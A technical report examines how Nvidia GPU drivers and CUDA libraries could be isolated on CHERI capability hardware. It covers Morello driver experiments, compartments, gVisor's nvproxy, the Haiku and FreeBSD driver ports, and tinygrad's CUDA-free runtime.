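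The model suggests that the overhead could be small for AI workloads. Large matrix multiplications keep a GPU busy for a long time per job, and CUDA programs submit jobs without calling the kernel driver. The Mali GPU on Morello relies on a scheduler in the kernel, so every job makes an extra trip between the kernel and the driver process. On an Nvidia GPU, most of the extra time would be spent on set-up. Finn's small CUDA program made 948 ioctl calls, and an extra 40 microseconds for each would add a one-time delay of about 0.04 seconds. A large training job would make more calls, and some would take longer, but it also runs for days or weeks.

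### What the experiment could not test

The overheads were measured on a single processor core. The researchers switched off Morello's other three cores because the new driver has several threads and would have used them better than the original driver did. This makes the comparison fairer, but it gives little indication of the overheads on a server with a hundred cores and eight GPUs.

The average compute overhead would probably have been lower if the researchers had tested all 22 programs in the benchmark suite. The suite uses OpenCL, which had no working open-source version for Morello's GPU, so they rewrote programs by hand as OpenGL compute shaders. To decide where to start, they measured how often each program submitted jobs on a PC with an Nvidia GPU. They rewrote the 13 with the highest rates, by which point the overheads had become negligible, and one from near the bottom as a check.

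Of the 38 graphics tests, 33 came from one benchmark program, which the researchers could compile as pure-capability code. The other five used three games and a scientific application, which needed many libraries that nobody had built as pure-capability code. For these, the researchers recorded the programs' graphics commands on an Intel machine and replayed them on Morello, which tests the driver but not the rest of each program.

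The experiment also left a security gap, because the version of CheriBSD with co-located processes could not revoke capabilities to freed memory. If an application shared a buffer with the driver and later freed it, the driver could keep its capability and use it to access whatever was stored in that memory next. Metzger and colleagues expect the fix to be small and fast, but have not built it.

The undocumented registers are a more serious problem. Arm gave documentation to Panfrost's developers, but the Cambridge researchers had none for this GPU and relied on a header file that lists register names without explaining them. They used the names to sort the registers into groups, such as power management and performance counters, and withheld the group that controls the page tables. They could not tell whether a register in another group could be used to bypass this restriction. Other GPUs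 have had similar weaknesses. Early Nvidia models had several indirect routes to their registers and video memory, and attackers found an exposed debugging interface in Apple's.

The design also protects the kernel better than it protects the applications' data. The driver process can have GPU buffers mapped into its own memory, and it receives the file descriptors that applications use to access the GPU. So a malicious driver could probably read the data that applications give the GPU, which on an AI server would include model weights. But it could no longer take over the whole machine, and the operating system could stop it from opening network connections, so getting the weights out would be harder.

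### Would it work for Nvidia's driver?

Metzger and colleagues expect their approach to work for larger drivers. They argue that the extra code in these drivers comes mostly from long lists of registers and from additional subsystems, while the basic parts (an MMU, buffers, jobs, interrupts and registers) are the same. They base this on open Linux drivers and say they could not inspect closed ones.

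Most of Nvidia's published `nvidia.ko` module is independent of the operating system, so somebody could supply the functions it needs in an ordinary process.

Other parts of Nvidia's design fit less well. The Cambridge prototype reuses DRM's scheduler and buffer management, but a server can run CUDA without Nvidia's DRM module, so the general support code would have to be built on something else. Panfrost's page-table code was easy to separate, at 822 lines, whereas Nvidia has a whole module for shared memory, `nvidia-uvm.ko`. Much of that module would have to stay in the kernel or go through a new interface, which someone would have to design and check.

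On a GPU with GSP firmware, unlike Morello's, blocking dangerous registers would not be enough if the driver could send the firmware a command with the same effect. The kernel would also have to inspect the commands and allow only safe ones. Gu and colleagues decoded 1,588 types of command.

| Step | What it requires | Position with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Redirect applications' requests to the driver process | Knowledge of the ioctl interface | Outsiders can work from the published headers |
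| Move the driver into a process | The kernel driver's source | Outsiders have it, but there is a lot of it |
| Keep page-table code in the kernel | Source, and an understanding of the GPU's MMU | Outsiders could try; Nvidia's help would make checking it easier |
| Decide which registers are safe | A full list of registers and their side effects | Only Nvidia can be sure |
| Decide which firmware commands are safe | Knowledge of what the firmware does with each | Only Nvidia can be sure |
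| Share an address space with applications | Pure-capability builds of every program and library in it | Nvidia would have to recompile `libcuda` and its other closed libraries |

The last step would also need new work on Linux, which most of Nvidia's AI customers use. Randal and colleagues describe co-located processes as immature even on CheriBSD, and nobody has yet studied whether they are feasible on Linux.

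The separate-process variant avoids both difficulties. Ordinary page tables isolate the driver from the applications, so a legacy program with a closed `libcuda` could still use the driver. On Morello's compute benchmarks, performance was about two percentage points worse on average without the shared address space.

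## Running Nvidia's binaries unmodified on a CHERI machine

A CHERI processor can run ordinary machine code, so an operator could install `libcuda` and the rest of Nvidia's closed libraries as Nvidia ships them. The operator would need no source code or help from Nvidia, provided that Nvidia builds CUDA for the processor's base instruction set. CHERI would not stop memory errors inside the libraries, so the machine's security would depend on the protections around them. No CHERI machine has a working Nvidia GPU, so the evidence comes from other legacy programs and from sandboxes on ordinary hardware.

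### How a CHERI kernel runs legacy programs

The processor checks a legacy program's loads and stores against the *default data capability* and its instruction fetches against the *program counter capability*. Every core has a special register for each capability (Kressel, Lefeuvre and Olivier, *Software Compartmentalization Trade-Offs with Hardware Capabilities*, 2023).

Suppose the default data capability covers addresses `0x10000000` to `0x1FFFFFFF`. A legacy load from `0x10004000` works normally, but a load from `0x20000000` raises an exception, even if the operating system has mapped memory there for another part of the program.

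For a normal legacy process, the kernel makes both capabilities cover the whole virtual address space, so page tables separate the process from others, as they do on a machine without CHERI.

These are called hybrid processes in CheriBSD. CheriBSD's *Userlevel process environments* explains that they run alongside pure-capability processes on either type of kernel, such as a legacy command shell next to a pure-capability SSH server. The operator of a GPU server could therefore recompile the network-facing programs and leave the CUDA application unmodified.

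System calls need more work, because a pure-capability kernel reaches a program's memory through capabilities and a legacy program supplies integers. CheriBSD converts them in a layer called `freebsd64`, which Davis describes in *Bringing memory safety to BSD with CHERI* (2026). When a legacy program asks to read 64 bytes from a file:

1. The program passes the address and length of its buffer as integers.
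2. The layer derives a new capability from the thread's default data capability, points it at the buffer and narrows its bounds to 64 bytes.
3. The rest of the kernel uses this capability as if a pure-capability program had supplied it.

If a kernel bug then writes 4,096 bytes instead of 64, the processor raises an exception. But the kernel has to trust the address and length it received. If the program passes the address of the wrong object, the kernel will overwrite that object. Some requests don't include a length. For a text string, the kernel often uses the bounds of the whole default data capability.

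CheriBSD's developers added more than 100 functions to the kernel to make these conversions possible. They keep legacy support because large programs take a long time to port. The Chromium web browser, for example, took about 18 person-months to reach basic functionality.

Nvidia's data-centre software is built for Linux, so Arm's Morello Linux is a closer match. It has a similar 64-bit compatibility layer, and CHERI Alliance's *Prior work on Linux adaptation* notes that its Debian system still runs as ordinary Arm code. Developers are continuing the work on RISC-V, and The Capable Hub's *Getting started with CHERI Linux on RISC-V* calls Morello Linux "soon-to-be deprecated".

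Arm first tried translating between the two ABIs in a user-space library, which would have left the kernel unchanged. Brodsky (2020), in *Morello and the challenges of a capability-based ABI*, judged ioctl "almost impossible to handle reliably" this way. The meaning of an ioctl argument depends on the driver. A search of Linux's source found 593 references to ioctl handlers, not counting drivers that companies such as Nvidia maintain separately.

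Morello Linux converts ioctl pointers inside each driver. In *Adding PCuABI support to drivers*, Brodsky tells developers to convert every pointer in a legacy request, including those inside structures, and warns that existing drivers sometimes pass their arguments along without converting them. So an unmodified `libcuda` would still need a modified `nvidia.ko`.

### Why pure-capability PyTorch cannot call a legacy `libcuda`

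If PyTorch were recompiled for CHERI and linked to Nvidia's closed libraries, the program would crash almost immediately. In a pure-capability CheriBSD process the default data capability is null, so the first ordinary load or store in `libcuda` would raise an exception.

A small piece of trusted code could install a wider default capability before each call and remove it afterwards. The next obstacle would be the layout of the data. `cuLaunchKernel`, the `libcuda` function that starts a GPU routine, takes an array of pointers to the routine's arguments. On Morello, the two sides would disagree about it as follows:

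| Bytes in the array | What `libcuda` expects | What pure-capability PyTorch stored |
|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | Address of argument 1 | Address of argument 1 |
| 8–15 | Address of argument 2 | Bounds and permissions for argument 1 |
| 16–23 | Address of argument 3 | Address of argument 2 |
| 24–31 | Address of argument 4 | Bounds and permissions for argument 2 |

`libcuda` would find the first argument, then treat a set of bounds as the address of the second.

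Pointers that the library returns to the application also fail. `cuMemAllocHost` allocates host memory and writes its address into a variable the caller supplies. The legacy library would write 8 bytes there, and PyTorch would read back 16 bytes without a valid tag.

Callbacks are even more awkward. An application can use `cuLaunchHostFunc` to have `libcuda` call one of the application's functions once the GPU has finished earlier work. `libcuda` would store the function's address as an integer and jump to it with the processor still in its mode for ordinary code. Moore (2025) explains in *About CHERI* that CHERI reuses existing instruction encodings, which access memory through capabilities only in a suitable mode. The processor would therefore misinterpret the callback's instructions. The pointer to the callback's data would also have lost its tag while passing through `libcuda`.

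A wrapper around each function could rebuild arrays in the old layout, turn returned addresses into capabilities and switch modes for callbacks. Nvidia's public headers describe the arguments, so writing the wrappers doesn't require the library's source. Keeping all of Nvidia's closed libraries on the legacy side would be simplest, because only the functions that PyTorch itself calls would then need wrappers.

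Wrappers alone would make the program work without making it safe. If `libcuda` had a default capability for the whole process during each call, a bug in it could still overwrite any of PyTorch's data.

### The whole application as a legacy process

The simplest arrangement is to run PyTorch, Python and Nvidia's libraries unmodified in one legacy process on a pure-capability kernel. Their pointers are all the same size, so no one has to write wrappers.

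This protects the kernel, including Nvidia's modules if somebody has ported them. An attacker who has taken over the application would find it harder to take over the operating system. However, CheriBSD's kernel would block only about a third of the past vulnerabilities that Li and colleagues examined. Inside the application, memory bugs remain as dangerous as they are today.

The slowdown should be small because the application's pointers stay at 8 bytes and CUDA programs launch work on the GPU without entering the kernel.

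### A compartment for the closed libraries

A narrower default data capability could confine Nvidia's libraries to part of the process. *CAP-VMs* (Sartakov, Vilanova and colleagues, 2022) describes a general system for confining legacy code this way, built so that cloud companies could isolate parts of an application without asking customers to recompile them.

Each compartment, or cVM, contains a program or library, a standard C library, and a *library operating system*, which provides Linux's services inside the compartment. All the compartments share one address space, but their default capabilities cover separate ranges of it. A trusted program called the Intravisor creates the compartments, holds capabilities to all their memory, and handles the few requests that need the host operating system. The Intravisor has about 5,200 lines of C and 100 of assembly. The host kernel ignores any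 system call a compartment makes directly.

When one compartment calls a function in another, it registers a buffer with the Intravisor instead of passing an ordinary pointer. The library operating system in the other compartment then uses a capability to copy data in or out. The capability-aware code stays inside the system software, so the application only needs changes where it communicates with other compartments.

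An attacker inside a compartment can run CHERI's capability instructions but has no capabilities for anything outside it except buffers that other compartments have shared. The attacker can't save these capabilities in memory for later use, because only the Intravisor may do that. To withdraw access to a buffer, the system therefore only has to clear a few registers and destroy the virtual device that represents the buffer.

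One experiment resembles the problem with PyTorch and `libcuda`. Sartakov and colleagues put the Python interpreter in one compartment and a compiled encryption library in another, and replaced the raw pointers that Python normally passes with shared buffers. The table includes this and their main tests with Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory:

| Test | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
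| Python and encryption library, 32 KB buffers | No isolation | Encryption 7% slower, decryption 12% slower |
| Python and encryption library, 16-byte buffers | No isolation | Overheads of 97% and 101% |
| Redis and a client | Separate processes using sockets | Up to 54% lower latency |
| Redis and the NGINX web server | Docker containers | 20–40% lower median latency |

Isolation adds little overhead when each call does a lot of work. It can also speed up programs that used to communicate through sockets, because they copy the data fewer times.

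The hardware limits what can be concluded from these numbers. The CHERI processor was a single-core design running at 100 MHz on a programmable chip. The NGINX test ran on a faster RISC-V board without CHERI, with ordinary instructions replacing the capability instructions, so it measured the software's speed with no isolation enforced.

Kressel and colleagues later measured similar compartments on a real Morello board. They adapted FlexOS, a research operating system that runs an application and its system software in one address space. Switching between compartments usually took fewer than 400 processor cycles, but took 900 to 1,000 when the necessary data was not in the cache. Isolating functions in an encryption library slowed the library by 0.1% to 12%. Isolating the file system from the SQLite database more than doubled the running time, because the program switched compartments about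 2.5 times per thousand instructions.

PyTorch calls CUDA far less often than SQLite calls its file system. If PyTorch made 100,000 calls a second (an illustrative figure) and each call spent 400 cycles on switching, the switches would use 40 million of a Morello core's 2.5 billion cycles per second, or 1.6%. Copying arguments would add to this.

A CUDA compartment would still need new software:

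- **A path to the GPU driver.** The library operating system in CAP-VMs can ask for disk access, networking, timers and threads, but not for Nvidia's ioctls. Somebody would have to add those requests and check them.
- **One continuous range of addresses.** A capability can't cover two separate ranges, so the compartment's range must include the library's heap, its command queues and the GPU registers that the kernel maps for it. Memory shared between the CPU and GPU adds a complication. gVisor's engineers found that Nvidia's module requires each mapping's address to match its offset in the device file.
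- **Shared buffers for PyTorch's data.** The weights would have to pass through these on their way to the GPU.

*Enabling Security on the Edge* (2025), which reuses the Intravisor for embedded devices, describes compartments that contain either hybrid or pure-capability code. PyTorch could therefore be recompiled as pure-capability code and share an address space with a legacy compartment for Nvidia's libraries.

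Compartments that share an address space have the same branch-prediction weakness as CheriBSD's co-located processes. Sartakov and colleagues excluded attacks that exploit this weakness from their analysis.

#### CheriBSD's library compartments

CheriBSD can also put each library of a program into its own compartment automatically, but only if the libraries are pure-capability code. *Library-based Compartmentalisation on CHERI*, by Gao and Watson, describes the mechanism. When a program calls a function in another library, the run-time linker routes the call through a short piece of code that switches to that library's stack, saves the return address in protected memory, and switches back when the function returns. In early tests, the overhead was a few percent at most.

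Library compartmentalization would suit `libcuda` because the programmer doesn't have to mark boundaries or rewrite calls. According to CheriBSD's *Library compartmentalization*, it also works with existing pure-capability binaries. The current `libcuda` binary will not work, but Nvidia could ship a compatible CHERI build without publishing the source.

The feature is also unfinished. CheriBSD's *compartmentalization* manual page warns that any compartment can read another's thread-local variables and that some function pointers bypass the switch between compartments. It also assumes that the compiler that produced each library is trustworthy, so customers would have to trust Nvidia's build system. According to CHERI Alliance's *User space support*, nobody has yet studied whether library compartments are feasible on Linux.

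### A separate process or virtual machine

Nvidia's libraries could instead run in their own legacy process. PyTorch would link to a small pure-capability library whose functions have the same names as CUDA's. For each call, this library would send a message to the legacy process, which would make the real call and return the result.

GPU addresses can pass between the processes unchanged, because they are plain integers that PyTorch never uses as host pointers. Data in host memory must be copied or placed in a shared buffer. To start a GPU routine, the small library must know the size of each argument so that it can copy the arguments into the message. For a callback, the legacy process sends a message back, and PyTorch runs the function itself.

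The main drawback is the extra time each call takes. Many CUDA calls don't need an immediate reply, so PyTorch could send several launches in a row without waiting. As with Morello's user-space GPU driver, programs that submit many small jobs would probably slow down most.

A virtual machine would also contain an ordinary Linux kernel and Nvidia's kernel modules. Nobody would have to port the modules to CHERI, and an attacker who took over the guest's kernel would still have to escape from the virtual machine to reach the host. The host would give the guest direct access to the GPU, as Google's cloud service does on conventional servers, and use an IOMMU to stop the GPU from accessing memory outside the guest.

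The CHERI Alliance's Linux roadmap describes Morello Linux's virtual machine support as early-stage and limited to ordinary Arm guests. The restriction on guests would not matter here, because the CUDA guest would be an ordinary Arm system and the pure-capability PyTorch could run on the host.

The virtual machine requires the least new work on Nvidia's code of all these arrangements. But the guest would gain nothing from CHERI, and its kernel would contain the same bugs as a conventional GPU server's.

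### How gVisor forwards Nvidia's requests

gVisor already forwards requests from unmodified CUDA programs on ordinary hardware. It is a sandbox whose central program, the *sentry*, handles an application's system calls in place of the host's Linux kernel. The sentry runs as an ordinary process with few privileges.

In *Running Stable Diffusion on GPU with gVisor*, Perot (2023) ran an image generator and its PyTorch code entirely inside the sandbox. One reason to do this is that many models came as Pickle files, which can run any Python code when a program loads them. A part of gVisor called nvproxy handles the GPU. When `libcuda` makes an ioctl call:

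1. The sentry looks for the command in its list for the installed driver version, and refuses the request if the command is missing.
2. It copies the request's structure, and everything the structure points to, into its own memory.
3. It replaces the application's pointers with pointers to these copies and sends the request to Nvidia's kernel module.
4. It copies the results back to the application.

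Because the driver receives the sentry's copy, the application cannot change the structure after the sentry has checked it.

Building the list of commands takes work because one of Nvidia's ioctls is a general control request that contains a second command number, and each of these control commands has its own parameters. According to gVisor's design document, a minimal CUDA program used 14 ioctls for the main module, 10 for the shared-memory module and more than 40 control commands. The program also used nine control commands that gVisor's engineers could not find in Nvidia's published code.

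Perot expected little slowdown, because most communication with the GPU goes through shared memory without involving the sentry, but published no measurements.

When the GPU needs a page that is in host memory, Nvidia's shared-memory module moves it automatically. The sentry can't intercept that event, so gVisor has to map the module's device file directly into the application. Mapping GPU memory takes an ioctl to prepare the mapping and a system call to create it. The driver lets different processes perform these steps, so a CHERI system could have a trusted process check the ioctl before the legacy process creates the mapping.

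#### Tracking each driver release

Since Nvidia can change the structures in any release, gVisor's nvproxy package has separate lists of commands and structures for each supported driver version, along with checksums for Nvidia's installers. In July 2025 it listed five supported GPU models, from the T4 to the H100.

Operators can't safely install a new Nvidia driver, even one that fixes a vulnerability, until gVisor's developers have checked it and added its version. Nvidia announces driver vulnerabilities in batches every three or four months, and gVisor's engineers said the announcements contained too little detail to tell how many of the vulnerabilities nvproxy could block.

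The published kernel modules make this upkeep possible. gVisor's developers copy the structure definitions from Nvidia's source into a separate package, which pkg.go.dev's *nvgpu* (2024) lists under the Apache 2.0 and MIT licences. Without the source, they would have to work out each structure's layout by observing the closed library.

The nvproxy code would also help with a CHERI port. To copy a request, it identifies which fields are pointers and how much memory each refers to. A CHERI kernel needs the same information to turn the addresses from `libcuda` into capabilities with suitable bounds.

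nvproxy does not move `libcuda` out of the application's process, however, and its designers explicitly excluded any extra isolation between GPU workloads. The process or virtual machine described above would forward PyTorch's CUDA calls, which are more frequent than the ioctls that nvproxy handles. A system could use both, with one layer between PyTorch and the CUDA libraries and another checking what those libraries send to the kernel.

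### A memory bug inside `libcuda`

Suppose a server loads a compiled GPU routine from a package that an attacker has tampered with. The file gives a false length for one of its sections. Because of a hypothetical bug, `libcuda` uses that length without checking it and copies too much data into a heap buffer. The overflow overwrites a nearby function pointer, and the attacker soon controls what `libcuda` does. At that moment, PyTorch has some of the model's weights in host memory and the rest on the GPU.

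If Nvidia had compiled `libcuda` as pure-capability code, the copy would have raised an exception when it passed the end of the buffer's bounds. In a legacy library, the processor sees a series of writes within the default data capability and allows them. What the attacker can do next depends on the arrangement:

| Attacker's next step | Whole application as a legacy process | Compartment | Separate process | Virtual machine |
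|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read PyTorch's host memory | Works | Limited to shared buffers | Limited to shared buffers | Limited to shared buffers |
| Read weights in GPU memory | Works | Works | Works | Works |
| Open a network connection | Works if the application has network access | Blocked if the Intravisor offers no network | Blocked if the kernel denies it | Blocked if the guest has no network |
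| Attack the host's kernel through Nvidia's module | Possible, though CHERI stops some attacks | Limited to requests that the Intravisor forwards | Possible, unless a filter blocks the request | Requires an escape from the virtual machine first |

None of the arrangements keeps the weights secret from a compromised `libcuda`. The library prepares the commands that copy weights to the GPU, and it can also prepare commands that copy them back to a buffer it can read. Isolation still protects data that PyTorch never gives to CUDA, such as encryption keys and login details.

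The attacker also has to get the weights off the machine. A compromised `libcuda` without network access could hide small amounts of data in the results it returns to PyTorch, for example in the last digits of numbers that the server later sends to users. A large model has hundreds of gigabytes of weights, so this would be very slow and would give the operator time to notice.

Blocking the network is harder when many servers train a model together. If NCCL runs in the isolated process with the CUDA libraries, that process needs network access to reach the other servers. The operator could allow connections only to other servers in the cluster, but the attacker could then try to send the weights to one of those servers and from there out of the cluster.

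## Taking Nvidia's driver to unsupported operating systems: Haiku and FreeBSD

No one has compiled Nvidia's kernel modules for CHERI, but people outside Nvidia have got its GPUs working on two operating systems for which it offers no CUDA. On Haiku, a small open-source desktop system, a developer ported the published modules and paired them with an open graphics driver. On FreeBSD, which CheriBSD is based on, Nvidia supplies a graphics driver, and users have found a way to run the Linux version of CUDA with it.

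### The Haiku port

A developer known as X512 announced the port in March 2025. According to X512, in *Haiku ❤ Nvidia (porting Nvidia driver for Turing+ GPUs)*, it had three parts:

1. X512 compiled the portion of Nvidia's modules that does not depend on the operating system, which took "minor effort".
2. X512 wrote a new layer to connect this code to Haiku's kernel, in place of Nvidia's layer for Linux.
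3. Programs also needed a user-space driver, and Nvidia has not published its own. X512 adapted NVK, Mesa's open driver for the Vulkan graphics interface. NVK normally sends its requests to Nouveau, but its code keeps the kernel interface separate, so X512 could add support for Nvidia's modules.

At first, only some simple Vulkan tests worked. Certain image buffers failed until X512 found that the requests that map GPU memory were missing a flag. A bug in the allocator for memory used during interrupts also crashed Haiku's kernel when several programs used the GPU at once. X512 fixed both problems and then got OpenGL programs running through Zink, a part of Mesa that translates OpenGL into Vulkan. A reply in the *Haiku ❤ Nvidia* thread explains that the driver could not handle multiple monitors at that stage because X512 had not yet ported `nvidia-modeset`.

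*Haiku gets accelerated NVIDIA graphics driver* (Holwerda, 2026) reported the first alpha release on New Year's Day. X512 named it Nebula to avoid confusion with Nvidia's official drivers. By then the source tree included `nvidia-modeset`. Version 0.0.2 added a missing Vulkan component and a tool for changing display modes in January.

People were still installing this version in the middle of the year. Posch (2026), in *Porting The Nvidia GPU Driver To Haiku For 3D Acceleration*, found that it ran 3D games at reasonable speeds. One user in the forum thread had used it for four months without problems. For others, every 3D program crashed until they installed two packages missing from Nebula's list of dependencies.

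Most of the remaining faults concerned displays. Monitors worked over HDMI but not DisplayPort, and X512 had no DisplayPort monitor at home for investigating the problem. X512 expected 3D acceleration to work even when display set-up failed, so these faults would matter little on a server. The driver can also use several GPUs for computing, although Haiku can display output from only one.

The port needs a GPU with a GSP, which rules out anything older than Turing. X512 expected the newest GPUs to work, but the alpha included firmware only for Turing and Ampere, and the forum thread lists the RTX 40 and 50 series as unsupported.

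That firmware is a closed Nvidia file from release 570.86.16, the same release as the source code. The recompiled module depends on it. In a log that one user posted in the thread, the module found the user's RTX 3060 and mapped its registers, but then failed to read the firmware file and shut the GPU down again.

CUDA is missing. When a user asked about GPU programming, X512 said that only Vulkan Compute, which lets programs run general calculations through Vulkan, was available. Posch explains that CUDA is not in the code Nvidia published.

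### How much work it took

Posch says the work took more than a year, and X512 seems to have done nearly all of it. X512 has not published a count of hours or lines of code. A second developer got an RTX 3080 Ti working, wrote a monitoring tool for it and offered patches. When version 0.0.2 came out, forum users noted that X512 had not yet merged six changes proposed by an outside contributor.

The work would probably have taken far longer with a typical Linux driver. X512 says that Linux's GPU drivers are very hard to port because they rely heavily on the kernel's internals, whereas Nvidia wrote most of its driver to be independent of Linux. X512 has also tried to port AMD's driver, which one forum user says is a lot of work because the driver is tied to Linux's graphics system. AMD publishes much more of its GPU software than Nvidia does, but the organisation of the kernel code mattered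 more for this kind of port.

The closed firmware helped as well, because X512 did not have to make the code that runs on the GSP work on Haiku.

Keeping the port up to date may be harder than writing it. In March 2025, an OSNews commenter had "zero confidence" that anyone would maintain it, because X512 had a record of impressive ports that later broke. Haiku's developers do not plan to add the port to their main repository. The alpha uses source from early 2025, and Nvidia has since fixed vulnerabilities in its modules. Haiku users can stay on the old release without breaking anything, since NVK and the ported modules come from the same package, but the bugs in that release will remain.

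### What Nvidia ships for FreeBSD

Nvidia makes a graphics driver for FreeBSD. *nvidia kmod*, the kernel module's entry in the FreeBSD software index FreshPorts, lists release 595.71.05 in May 2026, built from a download for x86-64 processors.

Nvidia's FreeBSD driver does not include CUDA. In 2017, a contributor to the mailing-list thread *CUDA and FreeBSD* explained that the Clang compiler could turn CUDA source into FreeBSD object files, but that Nvidia provided no CUDA runtime to link them with, so a programmer would have had to write a replacement. In April 2025, Aoki (2025), in *[Bug 284537] graphics/linux-rl9* noted that the native driver still had no CUDA support and that some users needed the Linux libraries instead. Guides from 2026 still use the Linux libraries, so a native version of CUDA almost certainly doesn't exist.

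FreeBSD can run Linux programs through a compatibility layer called the *Linuxulator*, with FreeBSD's kernel carrying out the Linux system calls itself. According to NVIDIA's installation guide, the FreeBSD kernel module includes support for this layer by default so that people can run Linux OpenGL programs. A Linux copy of `libcuda` can send its ioctls to the module through the same layer.

FreeBSD's developers have added one of the missing modules themselves. In August 2023 ashafer (2023) proposed packages containing `nvidia-drm`, which FreeBSD users need for modern desktop software. *FreeBSD Nvidia DRM driver* describes how the port patches Nvidia's Linux source and runs it on a FreeBSD component that imitates the Linux kernel's internal functions, instead of using a new layer written for FreeBSD. FreshPorts' *nvidia drm latest kmod devel* (2025) shows an update for Nvidia's 615 series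 in October 2026, so developers have maintained this port for three years.

### Running PyTorch through the Linuxulator

*Generative AI using Linuxulator and eGPU on FreeBSD* gives a full set of instructions from March 2026, for an RTX 4060 Ti on FreeBSD 14.4:

1. Install Nvidia's FreeBSD driver, release 580.119.02, and turn on the Linuxulator.
2. Install Nvidia's Linux libraries from the same release, along with a minimal copy of Rocky Linux 9.7.
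3. Build Python 3.10 inside the Linux directory and install the ordinary Linux version of PyTorch.
4. Run a short script that adds two 3×3 matrices on the GPU.

Nvidia's monitoring tool recognised the card, but the script stopped with CUDA error 304, meaning the operating system did not support a call. The guide's author fixed this by compiling a small C file, `uvm_ioctl_override.c`, into a library, `dummy-uvm.so`, and using `LD_PRELOAD` to load it before the program's other libraries. The script then added the matrices correctly, and an image upscaler and an image generator also worked.

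The author admits not knowing what the file does. Judging by its name, it intercepts ioctls meant for Nvidia's shared-memory module and returns its own responses. The FreeBSD packages in the guide include no equivalent of `nvidia-uvm.ko`, so programs that rely on memory moving automatically between the processor and the GPU probably won't work.

The method has several other weak points:

- **Versions can drift apart.** At one stage FreeBSD's package system tried to install a kernel module from release 580.105.08 with libraries from 580.95.05. The author had to select matching versions by hand.
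- **New GPUs may have to wait.** Cedro (2025), in *[Bug 287453] x11/nvidia-driver*, was still waiting for CUDA on the RTX 5000 series that November.
- **The override is easy to miss.** In the same bug report, Aoki knew of only one FreeBSD package that installed `dummy-uvm.so`, a set of Linux tools for AI.

Users have tried other ways to run the same binaries. *cuda working on freebsd using podman containers* puts Linux programs in containers and gives them access to the Linuxulator's Nvidia libraries. A tool called `nv-sglrun` loads Linux libraries into a native FreeBSD program, using a small library to translate between the two systems' C libraries. In *Can CUDA be installed on FreeBSD now?*, users ran the 3D program Blender with this translation library but had to restart it after a few renders, and they had not got `nvcc` to work.

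### Repeating the work on CheriBSD

A CheriBSD developer could combine parts of both approaches. Morello is an Arm machine, so Nvidia's x86-64 driver for FreeBSD would not run on it.

| Component | What exists now | What CheriBSD would need |
|---|---|---|
| Main kernel module | X512's port to Haiku; Nvidia's x86-64 driver for FreeBSD | The published source, a new layer for CheriBSD's kernel, and changes for capabilities |
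| GSP firmware | Nvidia's closed file | The same file, from the same release as the modules |
| NVK and the rest of Mesa | Works with X512's port | Recompilation as pure-capability code, including NVK's Rust code |
| `libcuda` and PyTorch | Linux binaries for x86 and Arm | The Arm binaries, running as legacy code |
| Linuxulator | Runs Linux CUDA programs on x86-64 FreeBSD | Conversion of addresses in Linux system calls to capabilities |
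| `dummy-uvm.so` | A small C file | Compilation as ordinary Arm code for the legacy process |

CheriBSD's `freebsd64` layer already converts addresses for legacy FreeBSD programs, and the Linuxulator would need equivalent code for Linux ones.

Leaving out the shared-memory module, as FreeBSD users do, would simplify a first port by avoiding the problem of restoring tags when pages return from GPU memory. But programs that depend on automatic page movement could not run.

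The NVK approach also requires Rust. Build output in the Haiku thread shows Mesa's build system looking for a Rust compiler. CheriBSD already runs Mesa with the Mali driver, but NVK would need the same CHERI support in Rust that Nova needs.

### What the ports suggest about CHERI

On both systems the kernel side works, but CUDA is either missing or an unmodified Linux binary. Haiku is evidence that publishing the kernel source solved the kernel half of the problem. FreeBSD is much weaker evidence because Nvidia makes the main FreeBSD module itself, and the community's `nvidia-drm` packages included one for driver series 510, which came out before Nvidia published its modules.

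A newer project suggests that outsiders may not need published source to write the kernel driver. Linuxiac's *Unofficial NVIDIA Linux Kernel Driver Emerges with CUDA Support* (2026) describes *nvdriver*, a replacement for `nvidia.ko` written mainly in Rust with AI-assisted reverse engineering. It runs on Linux with Nvidia's own CUDA libraries and supports unmodified PyTorch, cuDNN and NCCL. Its developers have tested it most on the Tesla V100, a Volta GPU that Nvidia's published modules do not support.

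nvdriver is still experimental, and its creator is looking for people to help maintain it. Like the FreeBSD users, its developers left `libcuda` as a binary.

Linux, FreeBSD and Haiku all use 8-byte pointers on x86-64, so none of these projects had to change the size of a pointer. The "minor effort" of compiling the portable code on Haiku is therefore almost no help in estimating how many structures and pointer conversions someone would have to fix for CHERI. The CheriBSD kernel is a better guide.

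The Haiku port gives some idea of how much work it takes to write the layer that connects Nvidia's code to a new kernel. X512 wrote Haiku's largely alone, while also working on NVK and displays. A CheriBSD developer would have to write this layer as well as make the pointer changes, but could borrow from FreeBSD's existing Linux compatibility code.

How far capabilities could reach would then depend on the user-space driver. X512 builds NVK and the kernel modules from the same headers. On CheriBSD, a developer could widen the pointer fields in those headers and recompile both, so that programs passed real capabilities to the driver. This would not be possible with `libcuda`, because it is closed source.

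## Replacing CUDA with open software

Only Nvidia can recompile `libcuda`, but others can write a replacement. A few projects have partly done this on ordinary machines. If one of them became good enough to train or serve a large model, an operator could compile it as pure-capability code and keep Nvidia's closed libraries off the server.

### Driving an Nvidia GPU without `libcuda`

tinygrad is an open-source machine-learning framework that Tiny Corp writes mostly in Python. According to tinygrad's *Runtimes*, it can use an Nvidia GPU in two ways. Its CUDA runtime calls Nvidia's libraries. Its NV runtime sends commands to the GPU itself, and the page lists Ampere and Ada GPUs as supported.

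The NV runtime needs the same set-up from Nvidia's kernel modules as `libcuda` does. xl0, in *Running kernels without CUDA libraries*, goes through much of it by hand on a laptop with an RTX 3080:

1. The program opens `/dev/nvidiactl` and creates a "root client" by sending `NVOS21_PARAMETERS`, the 32-byte structure that would grow to 48 bytes in pure-capability code. The driver returns a number that identifies the client in later requests.
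2. The program initialises the shared-memory module and asks for a list of GPUs.
3. It creates an object for the chosen GPU, and another for the GPU's user-mode registers.
4. It maps 64 KB of those registers into its own memory, which lets it start work without entering the kernel.

The notebook is unfinished, and xl0 goes back to CUDA functions to allocate memory and run a job. tinygrad's runtime also handles these steps. tinygrad's *HCQ Compatible Runtime* describes queues of commands that wait for a signal, run a program, copy data, or send a signal. Each GPU has a counter that keeps the jobs in order. If one job sets the counter to 41 when it finishes, the next job waits for 41, runs, and sets it to 42.

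Language models repeat the same operations for every word they produce, so tinygrad can build a queue once and update only the parts that change. CUDA has a similar feature called CUDA graphs.

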